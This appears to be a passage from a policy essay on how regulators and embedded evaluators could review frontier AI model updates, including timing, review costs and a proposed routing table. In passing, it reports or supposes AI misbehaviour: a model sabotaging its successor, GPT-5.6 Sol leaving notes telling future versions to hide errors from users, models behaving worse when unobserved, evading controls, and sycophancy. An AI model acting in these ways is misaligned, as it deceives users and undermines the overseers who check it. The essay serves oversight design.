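Access also gives reviewers more material than they can read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. A regulator that counted such an investigation as a full review would overstate how much a person had checked.

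The number of reviewers also limits how many updates can be examined in depth. In Apollo's pilot, six people will spend four months, or 24 person-months, studying one kind of danger at one company. If five developers each released one significant update a month and every update got a review of that size, the work would occupy 120 people full time, about as many as UK AISI's whole technical staff in 2025. Later reviews should be quicker, because much of a first pilot goes into learning how the company works, but reviewers would still have to reserve this depth for a few updates.

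Close access can also weaken the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including test questions. An evaluator who runs private tests on the developer's computers may reveal them to the developer, who could then train the next version to pass. Evaluators therefore need to replace some tests regularly or run them where the developer can't read them.

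### Danger before release

Both schemes must also specify when the review should happen. Apollo Research's main objection to existing practice is that outsiders usually test the final version shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model might also sabotage its successor while working as a research assistant inside the company. Final tests reveal little about whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

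According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. A reviewer who tested only the final model could miss this behaviour if later training had made it rarer or harder to notice.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer who claims a model is safe should be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that it never happened in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer could get most of the test evidence from the finished model, but would need training data, rewards, logs of internal use and details of the monitoring to check the other three claims.

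The regulator could approve the conditions in which intermediate versions of a model run during training, such as which networks an experimental agent can reach and who reads its logs. It could check these conditions before a training run and again when the company changes them, much as vehicle authorities approve an update process. A developer could object that review during training would be unworkable, because a model changes continuously and the company may save many intermediate versions. That is a good argument against approving each version, but a less persuasive one against approving the conditions in which they run.

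Review could also practically take place before a company first uses a new model internally. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic makes its staff wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. An evaluator could use those two weeks to test the model before it starts writing the company's code. *Certified Safe* would begin review before training for similar reasons, but it warns that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Inspectors would need access to computing records to detect such use, and staff who reported it would need protection.

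### The cost of waiting

Review before release can also keep a dangerous model in use while its fix waits. Suppose attackers get useful help from a flawed model 50 times a day, and a review takes 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. Waiting for the review would allow about 1,400 more cases. Releasing the fix at once might carry a 2 percent chance of introducing a worse fault, which would cause 1,000 cases a day until a reviewer found it five days later. That is an expected 100 cases, so it would be much better to release the fix first and review it quickly afterwards.

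The answer would change if the new fault could cause irreversible harm, or if the developer labelled ordinary updates as fixes. A narrow exception would reduce both risks by letting the developer immediately switch off a tool, tighten a filter or restore an approved version, but still making it wait before retraining the model. Even a tighter filter can hurt people, for instance by blocking advice about an overdose, so the evaluator should check it within days.

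### A possible routing rule

The following rule is an illustration that no government has adopted. It assumes a law that forbids developers from releasing a changed model or using it internally without the required approval. Developers would pay into a common fund. The central reviewer would choose the embedded evaluators and pay them from that fund, so that evaluators would not lose their income by angering one company.

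| Route | Changes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Changes that can't affect the model's answers or actions, such as a new billing page, or a return to an approved version | Safety staff log the change |
| Notify | Changes to instructions or filters that pass all the agreed behavioural tests | Safety staff release the change and send the results to the evaluator that day |
| Local approval | Further training, new tools, wider access or changes to internal monitoring | The evaluator approves before the change takes effect, inside the company or outside |
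| Central approval | A model from a new large training run, a weaker safeguard against severe harm, or any escalated change | The AI Office or a similar body approves |

Emergency restrictions would take effect immediately, with the evaluator's review due within five business days. An update would go to the central reviewer if any of these things happened:

- Its score on a test of dangerous abilities exceeded that of the last centrally approved version by more than an agreed margin.
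- It behaved worse in tests that it seemed not to recognise as tests.
- The developer withheld evidence that the evaluator considered necessary.
- The evaluator or a member of the safety staff objected to the release.
- Monitoring found a serious attempt to evade controls during internal use.

The browser update in the previous section would go to the evaluator, even though it increased the model's training compute by only a thousandth. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would go there too, because it involved further training. If OpenAI's testers had formally objected that the model "felt" slightly off, the update would have gone to the central reviewer despite its good results in the A/B test.

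The embedded evaluators would do most of the review work, because even a small increase in the central reviewer's load can make its queue much longer. They would need the authority to refuse an update, enough time to test it, and the freedom to contact the central reviewer without the company's permission. OpenAI's pilots do not yet provide all three.

The rule's weakest point is its dependence on behavioural tests. The score trigger works only if someone has thought to measure the relevant danger and the model doesn't hide it. A change to the system instructions could pass every agreed test, go through the notification route, and cause harm in a situation that neither the developer nor the evaluator had tested.
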